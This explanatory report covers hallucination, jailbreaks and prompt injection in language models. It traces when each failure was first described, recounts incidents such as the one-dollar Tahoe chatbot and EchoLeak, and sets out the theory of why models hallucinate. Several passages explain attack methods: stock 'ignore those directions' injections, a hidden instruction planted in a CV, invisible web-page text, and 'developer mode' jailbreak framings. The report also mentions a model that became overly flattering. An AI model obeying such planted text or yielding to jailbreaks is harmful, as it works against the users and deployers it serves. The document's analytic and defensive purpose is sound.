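# Hallucination, jailbreaks and prompt injection: AI incidents from failures that were known but not solved

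## What the three failures are and when they were first described

Hallucination, jailbreaks and prompt injection are three ways AI language models fail. A hallucination is a false or invented statement that a model presents as fact. A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. A prompt injection is an attack in which a model follows text from an untrusted source, such as an email or a web page, as if it were an instruction. All three have caused trouble outside the laboratory. Lawyers in the New York case *Mata v. Avianca* filed court decisions that ChatGPT had invented, and a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada pay for its chatbot's wrong answer about refunds. Researchers also found a flaw, EchoLeak, that could have let an email extract data from Microsoft's office assistant.

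Researchers had publicly described the failures behind these incidents beforehand, but nobody had found a reliable way to remove them. The harm may have come from a lack of knowledge, if the science needed to prevent it did not exist and companies were using the best methods available. It may also have come from a choice, if somebody knew of the limit, or easily could have, and released the product anyway. Both can be true of the same event, just as an engineer who doesn't know how to fix a flaw in a bridge can still decide whether to open it to traffic. The dates of the first descriptions show who could have known about each failure and when, but they can't establish whether the cause was ignorance, choice or both.

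### Models, system prompts and agents

A language model is a program trained on text. Given some text, it computes which token (a word or piece of a word) is likely to come next, adds one, and repeats. The developer is the company that trains the model, the deployer puts it into a product or service, and the user is the person who uses that product or service. OpenAI is both the developer and the deployer of ChatGPT.

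A deployer usually steers the model with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions in ordinary language that the software places before the user's text. A shop might use it to tell the model that it is a sales assistant and should discuss only shoes. Users do not normally see these instructions, but the model receives them and the user's text as one sequence of tokens. The software developer Simon Willison found this somewhat surprising. His *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022) explained that people were building products on GPT-3, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT, simply by joining the user's text to a prompt they had written in advance.

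An agent is a language model connected to tools that let it take actions such as sending email, running code or browsing the web. A model that only answers can mislead the people who read its answers, but an agent can do damage even when nobody reads its output.

### An example of each failure

In 2018, Google researchers used the word "hallucination" for machine translations that were "completely untethered from the source material" (Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues, 2018, *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*). *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt, 2021) includes a good example. The German original said that something would come to light only under more rigorous checks. The English output began "blood alone moves the wheel of history" and went on to call fighting a privilege.

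This early work judged output by whether it was faithful to a source. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) treated any part of a summary not supported by the original article as a hallucination, even if it was correct. One model, summarising a story about a London mayoral election, correctly gave the year as 2016, which did not appear in the article. But more than 90% of the material that models added from outside the article was wrong. Chatbots often answer without a source document, so "hallucination" has come to mean a statement that is false or made up.

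As an example of a jailbreak, suppose a chatbot refuses to write a rude limerick about the user's boss. The user then asks for a scene in which an ill-mannered poet recites one, and the chatbot writes it. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, described the usual pattern similarly. The user describes a hypothetical situation in which the chatbot has no restrictions, or pretends to switch on a "developer mode".

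Prompt injection comes in two forms. In the direct form, the attacker types the text into the system. In September 2022, the data scientist Riley Goodside gave what became the standard example, which Willison reproduced. The prompt told GPT-3 to translate a sentence from English into French. The sentence was an order to disregard those directions and print a joke phrase, and GPT-3 printed the phrase. Goodside then added a warning that the text might contain directions designed to trick the model, but GPT-3 printed the phrase again.

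In indirect prompt injection, the attacker never interacts with the system but plants text in something the model will read for someone else. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. One candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview. If the model complies, it has treated part of the CV as an instruction from the recruiter.

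A jailbreak and an indirect injection can look alike on the screen, since in both a model does something it should not. But in a jailbreak the user works against the developer's intent, while in an indirect injection an outsider works against the user, who may only have asked for a summary. This difference matters for blame because the recruiter, unlike the limerick writer, did not want the outcome. Direct injection falls between the two, since the attacker is the user, as in a jailbreak, but the target is usually the deployer's instructions.

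Usage in the field is looser than this. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) separates jailbreaks from injections by technique: a jailbreak disguises a malicious request as a benign one, while an injection disguises user input as a system-level instruction. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (2023), which grew out of a worldwide prompt-hacking competition, defines injection as overriding the original instructions in a prompt with special user input, so a user can do it alone. Willison, who proposed the name, complained in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that many people now take it to mean tricking a model into something embarrassing, when he had meant the mixing of trusted and untrusted text.

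### The one-dollar car

The best-known case that is hard to classify under these labels dates from December 2023. Chevrolet of Watsonville, a California dealership, had a website chatbot that ran on OpenAI's technology. Fullpath, a marketing-software company, had built the product, and General Motors told The Autopian that individual dealers signed up for it themselves (*Chevy Dealer’s AI Chatbot Allegedly Sold A New Tahoe For $1*). According to Business Insider's *A car dealership added an AI chatbot to its site* (2023), the incident began when Chris White, a musician and software engineer browsing for a car, noticed the words "powered by ChatGPT" and asked the chatbot for a computer program. It wrote one, and he posted the screenshots.

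Other visitors joined in. Chris Bakke instructed the chatbot to end every reply by declaring it a legally binding offer, however ridiculous the question. He then offered one dollar for a 2024 Chevrolet Tahoe, and the chatbot accepted. VentureBeat gave the car's usual starting price as $58,195. Colin Fraser posed as a manager and, according to DailyAI's *Chevy dealer’s chatbot tricked into selling car for $1* (2023), bargained a smaller car down from $18,633 to $17,300 with a resort weekend included.

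This incident is better classed as direct prompt injection than as a jailbreak. The user was the attacker, as in a jailbreak, but the attack defeated the deployer's setup, and OpenAI is unlikely to have trained its model to refuse to sell cars. The HackAPrompt definition also supports this label. The attack was not an indirect injection, because there was no outsider and no hidden text. The acceptance was false, since the dealership had agreed to nothing, but hallucination is a poor label because Bakke had dictated the crucial words and was not fooled by them.

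Nobody seems to have lost any money. Business Insider noted that the deal was not legally binding, and Above the Law (2024) reported that nobody had enforced it. Fullpath quickly took down the dealership's chatbot. Its chief executive, Horwitz (2023), presented the weekend as a success in *What Really Happened When Fullpath’s ChatGPT Chatbot Went Viral*. He counted 3,000 attempts to make the chatbot say silly things, of which 99% failed.

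That is the company's own count, and it still leaves about 30 successes. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) explains that such a rate should reassure a deployer less than it first appears to, because an attacker needs only one success. If each attempt works with probability *p*, the first success takes 1/*p* attempts on average, or a hundred at 1%. The chance of at least one success in *n* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, which at 1% is about 63% after a hundred attempts and 95% after three hundred. With thousands of people trying to get a car for a dollar, at least one success was almost certain.

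### Incidents, vulnerabilities and demonstrations

A vulnerability is a weakness that someone could use to do harm, whether or not anyone has. A demonstration is when someone, usually a researcher, shows that the weakness is real. An incident is an event in which someone suffered harm. By these definitions the Tahoe affair was a demonstration, though members of the public carried it out on a live product.

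Public catalogues use broader criteria. The AI Incident Database lists the Tahoe case as number 622, under the title *Chevrolet Dealer Chatbot Agrees to Sell Tahoe for $1*. The OECD, an intergovernmental body, does apply a harm test in its own monitor, but a generous one. Its entry *BMW Toronto AI Chatbot Offers Incorrect Buy-Back Price, Causing Customer Harm* (2026) concerns a dealer's chatbot that quoted a customer the wrong trade-in price. The dealership honoured the quote, but the entry, whose reasoning is AI-generated, still classes the case as an incident, citing financial and emotional harm. A count of "AI incidents" from either catalogue may therefore include events that caused little or no damage.

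Willison's 2025 article on prompt injection lists seventeen cases in which attackers could have stolen data through products such as Slack, GitHub Copilot Chat and ChatGPT. The cases are evidence of a widespread weakness, but they do not establish that anyone lost data. Vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by closing the route by which data could leave. This containment limits what an injected instruction can achieve, but the model may still follow such instructions.

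### Which came first, the warning or the harm

Researchers warned about hallucination years before the incidents in this report. Maynez and colleagues had trained annotators check summaries of 500 news articles, and found invented or distorted content in more than 70% of the single-sentence summaries. By February 2022 there was enough research for a long review, *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, which pointed out that translations can misinform users precisely because they are fluent.

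OpenAI also knew this when it released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, the date on a post by its co-founder Sam Altman in The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now*. The first limitation OpenAI (2022) listed in the launch announcement was that the model sometimes writes "plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers". It called the problem challenging to fix, in part because a model trained to be more cautious also declines questions it could answer correctly. Three months later, in a report on harm from chatbots' inaccuracies, Fortune (2023) noted that researchers had already known of the tendency.

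The same list of limitations describes jailbreaks without naming them. OpenAI wrote that the model would "sometimes respond to harmful instructions" and that it expected its content filter to miss some cases. By 4 December Willison had posted about a "new AI game" of asking for ideas for crimes, and Greshake and colleagues wrote that many users reported jailbreaks shortly after the release. They also cited early academic work by Kang and colleagues, who had adapted techniques from conventional computer security to get past providers' filters. The first harm is much harder to date than the first description, because the attacker is also the user and has little reason to report it.

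Prompt injection has a more complicated history because the first report was private. Jon Cefalu of Preamble, an AI safety startup, wrote to OpenAI on 3 May 2022, and OpenAI confirmed receipt within half an hour, according to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022). That December, Selvi (2022) of the security firm NCC Group wrote in *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks* that Cefalu reported the flaw in May and Goodside made it public in September. Goodside's post is dated 12 September in one copy of Willison's article, but Willison, writing that same day, wrote that it appeared "yesterday". Time zones probably account for the difference.

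On 15 September Twitter users took over a bot that promoted remote work. They got it to repeat nonsense, and in one exchange that Willison preserved, it threatened to overthrow the president if he did not support remote work. *GPT-3-Based Twitter Bot Hijacked Using Prompt Injection Attacks* records the event in the AI Incident Database, and a news report there adds that hundreds of people joined in before the bot shut down. Preamble released its correspondence a week later. In a comment on Schneier's (2022) security blog, Cefalu said he was releasing it because the attack was now in use "in the wild".

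Willison knew how to beat the older attacks on web software, but on 16 September, in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection*, Willison (2022) wrote, "I have no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection!" Preamble's researchers had published their paper, *Evaluating the Susceptibility of Pre-Trained Language Models via Handcrafted Adversarial Examples*, days before the takeover of the remote-work bot, according to the news report in the AI Incident Database. In November, *Ignore Previous Prompt* (Perez and Ribeiro, 2022) showed that simple handwritten inputs could divert GPT-3 from its task or make it reveal its instructions, and that an attacker needed little skill.

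| Failure | Early descriptions | Notable trouble | What kind of event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 2018: Agarwal and colleagues, on translation. May 2020: Maynez and colleagues, on summaries. 30 November 2022: OpenAI, on ChatGPT | 2023: *Mata v. Avianca* | Incident |
| Jailbreak | 30 November 2022: OpenAI, on harmful instructions. 4 December 2022: Willison, on the "game" | No agreed first case | – |
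| Direct prompt injection | 3 May 2022: Preamble, in private, then in a paper that September. 12 September 2022: Willison, on Goodside's example. 17 November 2022: Perez and Ribeiro | 15 September 2022: the remote-work bot. December 2023: the one-dollar car | Embarrassment, no known financial loss |
| Indirect prompt injection | February 2023: Greshake and colleagues | June 2025: EchoLeak | Vulnerability |

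The lead times in the table vary widely. The people behind the remote-work bot had at most a few days of public warning, so it would be harsh to say that they chose to ignore the literature. OpenAI had had Preamble's report for more than four months. Its list of limitations for ChatGPT did not mention prompt injection, but that omission can reasonably be defended because ChatGPT did not read other people's emails or web pages at launch. Preamble concedes in *5 Years of Defending AI and the Vulnerability Class* that the flaw posed no critical threat to customers in 2022, when models had no connection to outside systems.

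Companies soon made those connections. Within months of ChatGPT's release, Greshake and colleagues could cite Bing Chat, Microsoft 365 Copilot and a series of ChatGPT plugins as examples. They showed that invisible text on a web page could steer the Bing assistant in the browser's sidebar, and they outlined attacks on assistants that read and send email. They also wrote that effective mitigations were lacking and that companies were integrating models faster than safety work was advancing. EchoLeak, a flaw in an assistant of this kind, became public 28 months after they first posted the paper.

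## When a failure counts as documented, unsolved and avoidable

EchoLeak became public twenty-eight months after the paper by Greshake and colleagues, long enough for someone at Microsoft to have read it. It is harder to say whether the attacks in the paper were similar enough to EchoLeak to serve as a warning, and what a reader could have done about them. Answering these questions requires narrower definitions of "documented", "unsolved" and "avoidable" than usual.

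### Documented

A failure is documented for a particular person if, before the harm, a specific enough description existed where that person could reasonably have found it. Prompt injection was documented for OpenAI in May 2022, when it received Preamble's private report, but not for the people behind the remote-work bot until September. Whether a failure is documented can therefore differ between a researcher, a developer, a deployer and a user on the same day. A lawyer using ChatGPT in early 2023 may never have seen the limitations listed in OpenAI's launch announcement.

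*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) offers a useful test of how specific the description of a failure must be. It puts two incidents in the same failure mode if the same concrete mitigation would detect or prevent both, and it rules out advice like "be more careful" as too vague to count. By this test, the 2018 research on translation was only a weak warning about invented court decisions. People can catch a mistranslation by comparing it with the original, but they have nothing to compare when a chatbot answers without a source document. OpenAI's 2022 warning about plausible but incorrect answers was much closer to the problem of invented decisions.

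Sometimes only part of a failure is documented. In April 2025 an OpenAI update made its GPT-4o model overly flattering. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) points out that earlier research had described how users' feedback can reward agreeable answers over correct ones. But OpenAI wrote that the problem may have come from combining several changes that had each looked beneficial. Apparently no one had documented the effect of that combination.

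### Unsolved

A failure is unsolved at a given date if no method available then reliably removes it while keeping the product usable for its purpose. If the product did not have to remain usable, hallucination would already count as solved, because a chatbot can avoid all false statements by declining every question.

An unsolved failure can still be reducible (made to happen less often) or containable (made to do less damage). Suppose a shop's chatbot misstates the returns period in 5% of its answers on the subject. Better training might reduce this to 0.5%. The shop could contain the harm to customers by promising to honour whatever period the chatbot quotes, although the chatbot would still make the mistake. The shop could also bypass the model and show the text of its policy whenever someone asks about returns. This would remove the error for that question, so whether a failure is unsolved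 depends on the task.

"Impossible to remove in principle" is a much stronger claim, because it requires an argument that no future method could work. David C writes only that prompt injection may never be totally mitigated and that the best one can hope for is to reduce the likelihood or impact of attacks. The weaker claim is enough to explain an incident, since a deployer in 2023 could use only the methods available then.

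### Avoidable

A harm is avoidable if some option open at the time would have prevented it, such as a narrower use, a human check or no deployment. This very broad definition covers almost every harm from a chatbot, because nobody has to release one. It is more useful to ask what people would have had to give up to avoid the harm.

NCSC's *A method to assess 'forgivable' vs 'unforgivable' vulnerabilities* gives a rough measure of how easily a vulnerability could have been avoided. It scores each mitigation from 1 to 3 on cost, on how widely people know and understand it, and on technical feasibility. A total of 3 or 4 counts as easy and 7 to 9 as hard. Checking that input has the expected form scores 3, while choosing a safer programming language scores 8. A vulnerability with easy mitigations is "unforgivable", a term from a 2007 paper by MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation. The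 scores are for mitigations that developers build in from the start, and the NCSC notes that cost and difficulty rise dramatically if they are added later.

The NCSC designed its three questions for conventional software, but they suit a human check on a chatbot just as well: what would the check cost, did the deployer know it was needed, and would it work?

### Two counterfactual tests

Two dates are enough to classify a failure: when the person responsible could have found a specific description of it, and when that person could have obtained a reliable remedy. If the harm came before the first date, the failure was unknown. If it came between the two dates, the failure was known but unsolved. If it came after the second, a reliable remedy was available but not used.

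Two tests can then be used to examine the causes of a harm. The knowledge test is whether the harm would still have happened if the company had released the same product for the same use, but with a reliable remedy built in. The decision test is whether it would still have happened if the company or the user had chosen a different option, knowing only what people knew then.

| Group | Would a new remedy have prevented the harm? | Would a different decision have prevented it? |
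|---|---|---|
| Unknown failure | Yes, if somebody had discovered the failure first | Perhaps, through general caution such as a small trial |
| Known-but-unsolved failure | Usually yes | Often yes, at a price |
| Skipped fix | No new remedy was necessary | Yes, by applying the existing one |

In the middle row both answers can be yes, because a harm can have more than one necessary condition. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) judged that hallucination and "improper use" were both necessary for the harm in cases where someone presented AI-generated falsehoods in court. Improper use here means that a user did work subject to professional standards and failed to review the output properly. All of the harm would have been prevented if the model had not invented cases or if the lawyer had looked them up, so it makes little sense to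 ask what percentage of it came from missing knowledge.

The answers are sometimes no. A scammer who got a jailbroken model to write a fraudulent email might have managed without the model, in which case a perfect defence against jailbreaks would not have prevented the fraud. The decision test is informative only if the alternative is specific, because "they should have been more careful" would pass it in every case.

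### SQL injection as a test case

SQL is a language in which programs send commands to databases. SQL injection is possible when a website builds a command by joining its own text to whatever a visitor typed. An attacker types something that the database treats as part of the command, and may then be able to read or change the entire database. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database treats the text only as data. Language models have no equivalent way to separate instructions from data.

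The hacker magazine Phrack described SQL injection on Christmas Day 1998, in an article that eWeek's *An Unpleasant Anniversary* (2009) calls probably the first public mention of the attack. The widely used database MySQL introduced prepared statements, which make parameterised queries possible, in June 2004, according to *Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems* (2024), by the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, and the FBI. Yet David C puts the peak of the attacks around 2010.

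For a website running on MySQL, SQL injection was a known but unsolved failure for about five and a half years. After that, a fix was available, and sites that were still vulnerable had skipped it. The fix may have arrived at a different time for other databases. By the peak it was hardly obscure, since MITRE's 2010 list of mitigations recommended mechanisms that automatically separate data from code. For harms at the peak, the answer is no on the knowledge test and yes on the decision test.

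Tom Cross, a research manager at IBM, told eWeek in 2009 that criminals had learned to exploit the flaw broadly only in the previous year or year and a half. A deployer who looked at the damage in 2005 might have concluded that the risk was small, even though attackers would soon use the same flaw widely. A few years with little damage are therefore weak evidence that a documented flaw is harmless.

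Not every victim's supplier was equally careless, however. A company starting a website in 2010 could use parameterised queries from the first day, while one with a large site from 2002 had to find and rewrite old code, a much harder task by the NCSC's reasoning. An easy mitigation can also be unreliable. The NCSC rates two of its three listed mitigations for SQL injection as easy, but these are input validation and output encoding, not parameterised queries. CISA and the FBI warn that the related technique of cleaning up suspicious input is brittle and that attackers frequently get around it. A company that relied on such filtering had reduced the problem but had not applied the fix, which was to use parameterised queries.

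David C writes that, after a decade of breaches, better defaults and approaches made SQL injection rare in websites. It has lasted longer in commercial software. Twenty years after the MySQL release, attackers used SQL injection against a file-transfer product and affected thousands of organisations, and CISA and the FBI then issued their alert. So even if someone found a cure for prompt injection, it might take many years to reach most products.

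### How incident databases record causes

Ideally one could look up how many AI incidents fall into each group. No existing database or taxonomy seems to allow this.

The Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) taxonomy is the most direct attempt at coding technical causes. Pittaras and McGregor (2022) developed it for the AI Incident Database in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*. Experts read public reports, infer how the system worked and assign causes such as "distributional bias". The first 41 incidents received an average of 3.78 technical causes each. Every cause is labelled "known" or "potential", which the AI Incident Database's *GMF* page defines as how certain the annotator is that the cause applies. The labels therefore don't identify failures that were documented beforehand, since a flaw discovered only after the incident could still be labelled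 "known". Pittaras and McGregor left organisational causes for later work.

A second taxonomy, from MIT, records whether an AI or a human was the main cause, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether the risk arose before or after deployment. The AI Incident Database's *MIT* page shows these labels for 988 incidents, of which 560 are "unintentional" and 958 "post-deployment". A failure nobody knew about and a failure with a known fix that was skipped would usually receive the same labels. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) also found that no taxonomy covered the whole database. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) gives the database's size as 1,366 incidents in March 2026.

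Li and colleagues come closer, because they allow several causes per incident and include human ones. In 499 incidents involving generative AI, they found hallucination 56 times, weakness against adversarial prompts 19 times, improper use 23 times, and developers' failure to anticipate a plausible use six times. But they don't record whether a remedy existed, and when reports left the harm unclear, they coded the worst case they could imagine. They describe their analysis as strictly correlative.

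A detailed technical account of a failure doesn't necessarily show whether it was already known or could have been avoided. All 150 incidents in *Compound AI System Reliability* (2026) came with a root-cause analysis. The paper sorts them into 23 failure modes and attributes 8% to hallucination when the model received noisy context. Its researchers coded where each failure began, how it spread and how long it took to detect, but not when anyone had first described it. In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) record safeguards and remediation for 487 events involving agents. They left the performance of safeguards out of their statistics because the sources had too little information about it. Their registry also has no comparison systems, so it can't show what would have happened with a different safeguard.

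Aviation investigators can classify decisions as well as malfunctions. Ezell and colleagues describe an aviation classification with four levels, from individual errors up to supervision and organisational influences, which includes the category "planned inappropriate operations". To do the same for AI, an investigator would need to know what a company believed before release. Sidhu and colleagues suggest keeping registers of the risks a company has accepted and records of who approved what.

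Companies have a reason not to volunteer such records. McGregor, founder of the AI Incident Database, explains in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026) that a frank written account of a harm could become evidence in a lawsuit. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) report in *From Incidents to Insights* that only 5.8% of the incidents added after the database began collecting official responses had one. Sorting incidents into the three groups therefore has to be done case by case, using court rulings, security advisories and dated publications.

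### An invented example: the support chatbot

Even a complete record would not establish whether a deployment was reasonable. The following example and its figures are invented. A company's support chatbot gives 100,000 answers a month, 500 (0.5%) of them wrong, and no available method removes the errors. After running costs, each answer saves the company $1.50 in staff time, or $150,000 a month in total. Each wrong answer causes an average loss of $40, which the company pays in full. An employee can check each answer before it is sent, which costs $1 per answer and catches 90% of the errors.

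Without the check, errors cost $20,000 a month and the company comes out $130,000 ahead. Checking everything would cost $100,000 and prevent only $18,000 of losses. The failure is unsolved and the company could avoid it, but deploying the chatbot unchecked is still sensible.

This changes if errors are more expensive. The check pays for itself once the average loss exceeds 1/(0.9 × 0.005), or about $222. If the average loss exceeds $1,000, the company should not deploy the chatbot even with the check, because the 50 errors the check misses each month would cost more than the $50,000 that remains after paying for checking. The table compares a loss of $40 with one of $400.

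| Option | Monthly result at $40 per error | Monthly result at $400 per error |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot without a check | +$130,000 | −$50,000 |
| Chatbot with every answer checked | +$48,000 | +$30,000 |
| No chatbot | $0 | $0 |

Now suppose that a wrong answer causes $400 of losses but the company pays only $40 of this. Its customers bear the other $360, perhaps in late fees or missed bookings. The company's accounts look the same as in the $40 column, so it leaves the answers unchecked and gains $130,000. The customers lose $180,000, which leaves the company and its customers together $50,000 worse off. The state of the science is the same in both cases, and only the size of the loss and who pays for it have changed.

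Something like this seems to happen in practice. CISA and the FBI complain that customers suffer most of the harm when software makers decide not to build in security. Li and colleagues found that most reported harms from generative AI fell on people who had not used the system. Much of that harm came from malicious use, though. Hallucination was the failure most often associated with harm to users, like the customers here.

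Averages can hide rare, large losses. A mean loss of $40 could come from 499 harmless mistakes and one that costs somebody $20,000. The calculation also assumes that errors occur at a steady rate, which is reasonable for hallucination but much less so for jailbreaks or prompt injection, where an attacker can keep trying and will aim for the most valuable target.

The company could also check only some of the answers. Suppose that 5% of the answers concern refunds and account for 80% of the losses. Checking only those answers would cost $5,000 a month and prevent 72% of the losses. The company's own gain would rise from $130,000 to $139,400, even if it still paid only $40 per error. Counting the full loss of $400 per error, the company and its customers together would be $89,000 ahead, compared with $30,000 if employees checked every answer.

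## Why language models still state false things as fact

The last example did not explain why its support chatbot gave wrong answers at a fixed rate. Real chatbots develop this tendency over two stages of training. In pretraining, a developer produces a base model by training it to predict a huge collection of text. In post-training, the developer adjusts the base model to answer questions helpfully and refuse harmful requests. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that pretraining makes models prone to making things up, and that this survives post-training because the usual tests reward guessing.

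### How learning to predict text leads to errors

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) gives the example of a sentence reporting that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" is working well, because people often write such sentences. But if a model generates a new sentence of this kind, it will almost certainly be false, because there are far more possible combinations of people, meals and restaurants than lunches that took place. A good predictor has to treat such sentences as likely even though it has no way to separate the true ones from the false ones.

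Kalai and colleagues made this precise by comparing two tasks. One is to generate text. The other is a test they call Is-It-Valid, in which a program has to say whether a given text is valid or an error. Half of the test examples come from the training text, which the theorem assumes to be free of errors. The other half are errors picked at random. Any language model can take this test if one counts a text as "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The theorem is then:

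err ≥ 2*m* − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is wrong, *m* is the share of the test that the model gets wrong, and |V| is the number of valid texts. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between the share of the model's output that lies above the 1/|E| threshold and the share of real text that does.

The factor of 2 comes from the two ways to fail the test. The first is to accept an error. An accepted error has a probability above 1/|E| in the model's output but only 1/(2|E|) in the test, so the model generates it at least twice as often as the test contains it. The second is to reject a valid text because the model gave it a low probability, meaning at most 1/|E|. If such texts are common in real writing, a similar share of a calibrated model's output must also be low-probability texts. Valid low-probability texts can make up at most |V|/|E|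 of the output, because there are only |V| valid texts. The rest of the low-probability output must be errors.

The corrections can be small. A question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know", so |V|/|E| is about 0.5%. If a model got 10% of the test wrong and δ was 1%, at least about 18.5% of its output would be wrong.

The theorem allows a model that makes no errors, such as one that always outputs "I don't know". Such a model is badly calibrated, so δ is large and the bound does not imply any errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining keeps δ small. If a model gave too much or too little total probability to the texts above the threshold, rescaling those probabilities would improve its training score, and training tends to find such improvements. Post-training can worsen calibration. OpenAI's charts for GPT-4 show good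 calibration on multiple-choice questions before that stage and worse calibration after it.

### Facts that appear only once

Some facts, such as those of arithmetic, follow a pattern that a model can learn. Others, such as a person's birthday, follow no pattern, so a model has to see them in its training data. Both papers use a method from Alan Turing to estimate how many such facts a model has missed. For example, if 20% of a birdwatcher's sightings are of species she has seen exactly once, the chance that her next sighting will be of a new species is also about 20%.

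The same reasoning applies to training text. If 20% of the birthday facts in it appear once, about 20% of the birthday facts in further text of the same kind would be new. A calibrated base model therefore gives new birthdays about 20% of its output on the subject, but it has no way to know the right dates, and nearly all of those it produces will be wrong. The full bound, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is:

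err ≥ *s* − 2/*K* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

In this formula, *s* is the share of training examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer, *K* is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, and *N* is the number of training examples. With *s* at 20%, *K* at 364, a billion examples and perfect calibration, the error rate is at least 19%. With only a million examples, this lower bound falls to about 8%, because the third term grows to almost 12%. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model's error rate need not be much higher than *s*, so the lower bound is close to the best possible for facts of this type.

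The proof assumes that each question has one right answer, chosen at random and independently of the others, with only one way to write it. Real facts fit these assumptions less well, so Kalai and colleagues expect real error rates to be higher.

The bound does not explain invented references, one of the most notorious kinds of hallucination. Authors and publishers advertise their work, so a book or article title usually appears many times in the training text. Kalai and Vempala therefore concluded that inventing references is not statistically necessary. The same is probably true of court decisions that later courts often cite. Models still invented both, and a likely reason is that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

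Other errors occur because the model is badly suited to the task. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. It receives text as tokens, which can span several letters. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that reasons step by step before answering, spelled the word out and correctly counted one. Improving the model can remove errors like these.

### Tests that reward guessing

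Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know", but most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and zero for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess therefore never scores lower than abstaining, and a guess with a 5% chance of being right scores 0.05 points on average.

Kalai and colleagues propose subtracting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer, where *t* is the confidence the test requires. If the model's chance of being right is *c*, a guess earns *c* − (1 − *c*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) points on average, which is above zero only when *c* is greater than *t*. For *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points (the 2025 paper misprints it as 2). A model with an 80% chance of being right should then answer, because its expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, but at 70% it should abstain, because the expected score is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2.

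Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) revised the paper for *Nature* under the title *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They want each test question to state the penalty for a wrong answer, because how cautious a model should be depends on what it is used for. Inventing the capacity of an elevator, for example, does more harm than inventing the meaning of an acronym.

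A comparison of two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions, shows how much accuracy scores can hide. The o4-mini model got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and left 2.6% unanswered. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and left 63.2% unanswered. The higher accuracy score went to o4-mini, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers. When both models were told to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose to 21.8% and o4-mini's was 20.2%. GPT-5-mini's lower score had apparently come from declining questions it would sometimes have guessed correctly, rather than from knowing less.

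Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses an AI model to grade replies on a ten-point scale. Judging by its instructions, "I don't know" could earn a 3 or 4, while a fair answer containing hallucinations earns a 5 or 6.

This is good evidence that the incentive exists, but it doesn't show how much hallucination it causes. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it scored below o4-mini on SimpleQA, so developers can resist the incentive when they want to. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI, which has an interest in an explanation that puts much of the blame on the field's shared tests.

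### The dispute over whether hallucination is inevitable

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, make the much stronger claim that no improvement in models or data can eliminate hallucination. Their proof uses diagonalisation, a technique Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. They number all models and all possible questions, then define a world in which the right answer to question 1 differs from model 1's output, the right answer to question 2 differs from model 2's, and so on. Every model is then wrong at least once. If the right answer to each question n instead differs from the outputs of all models from 1 to n, every model is wrong infinitely often.

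The proof assumes that every question has exactly one correct output, that a computer program could produce all of these outputs, and that models learn only from pairs of questions and answers. It also lets the mathematician choose the facts after seeing the models, so it shows that any given model hallucinates in some possible world. Xu and colleagues conclude that real models hallucinate in the real world too, but this conclusion has less support than the theorem, because real facts, such as those of geography or law, were not chosen to make a particular model fail.

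Much of the disagreement is about whether "I don't know" counts as a hallucination. Xu and colleagues formally define a hallucination as any output other than the one correct answer, so it counts. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025), a later proof of the same kind, considers a request for a sentence that the model is incapable of writing, and treats silence or refusal as a failure to complete the task. In ordinary usage, a hallucination is a false statement presented as fact, so a refusal is not one, though it may be useless.

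Kalai and colleagues reply that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. Their counterexample is a system with a calculator and a database of questions and answers, which outputs "I don't know" when neither applies. If the database is correct, the system never hallucinates. Xu and colleagues concede that a model that never answers never hallucinates. They also accept that their theorem for all models does not apply to one that draws on an outside source such as a database, though they doubt that this scales well.

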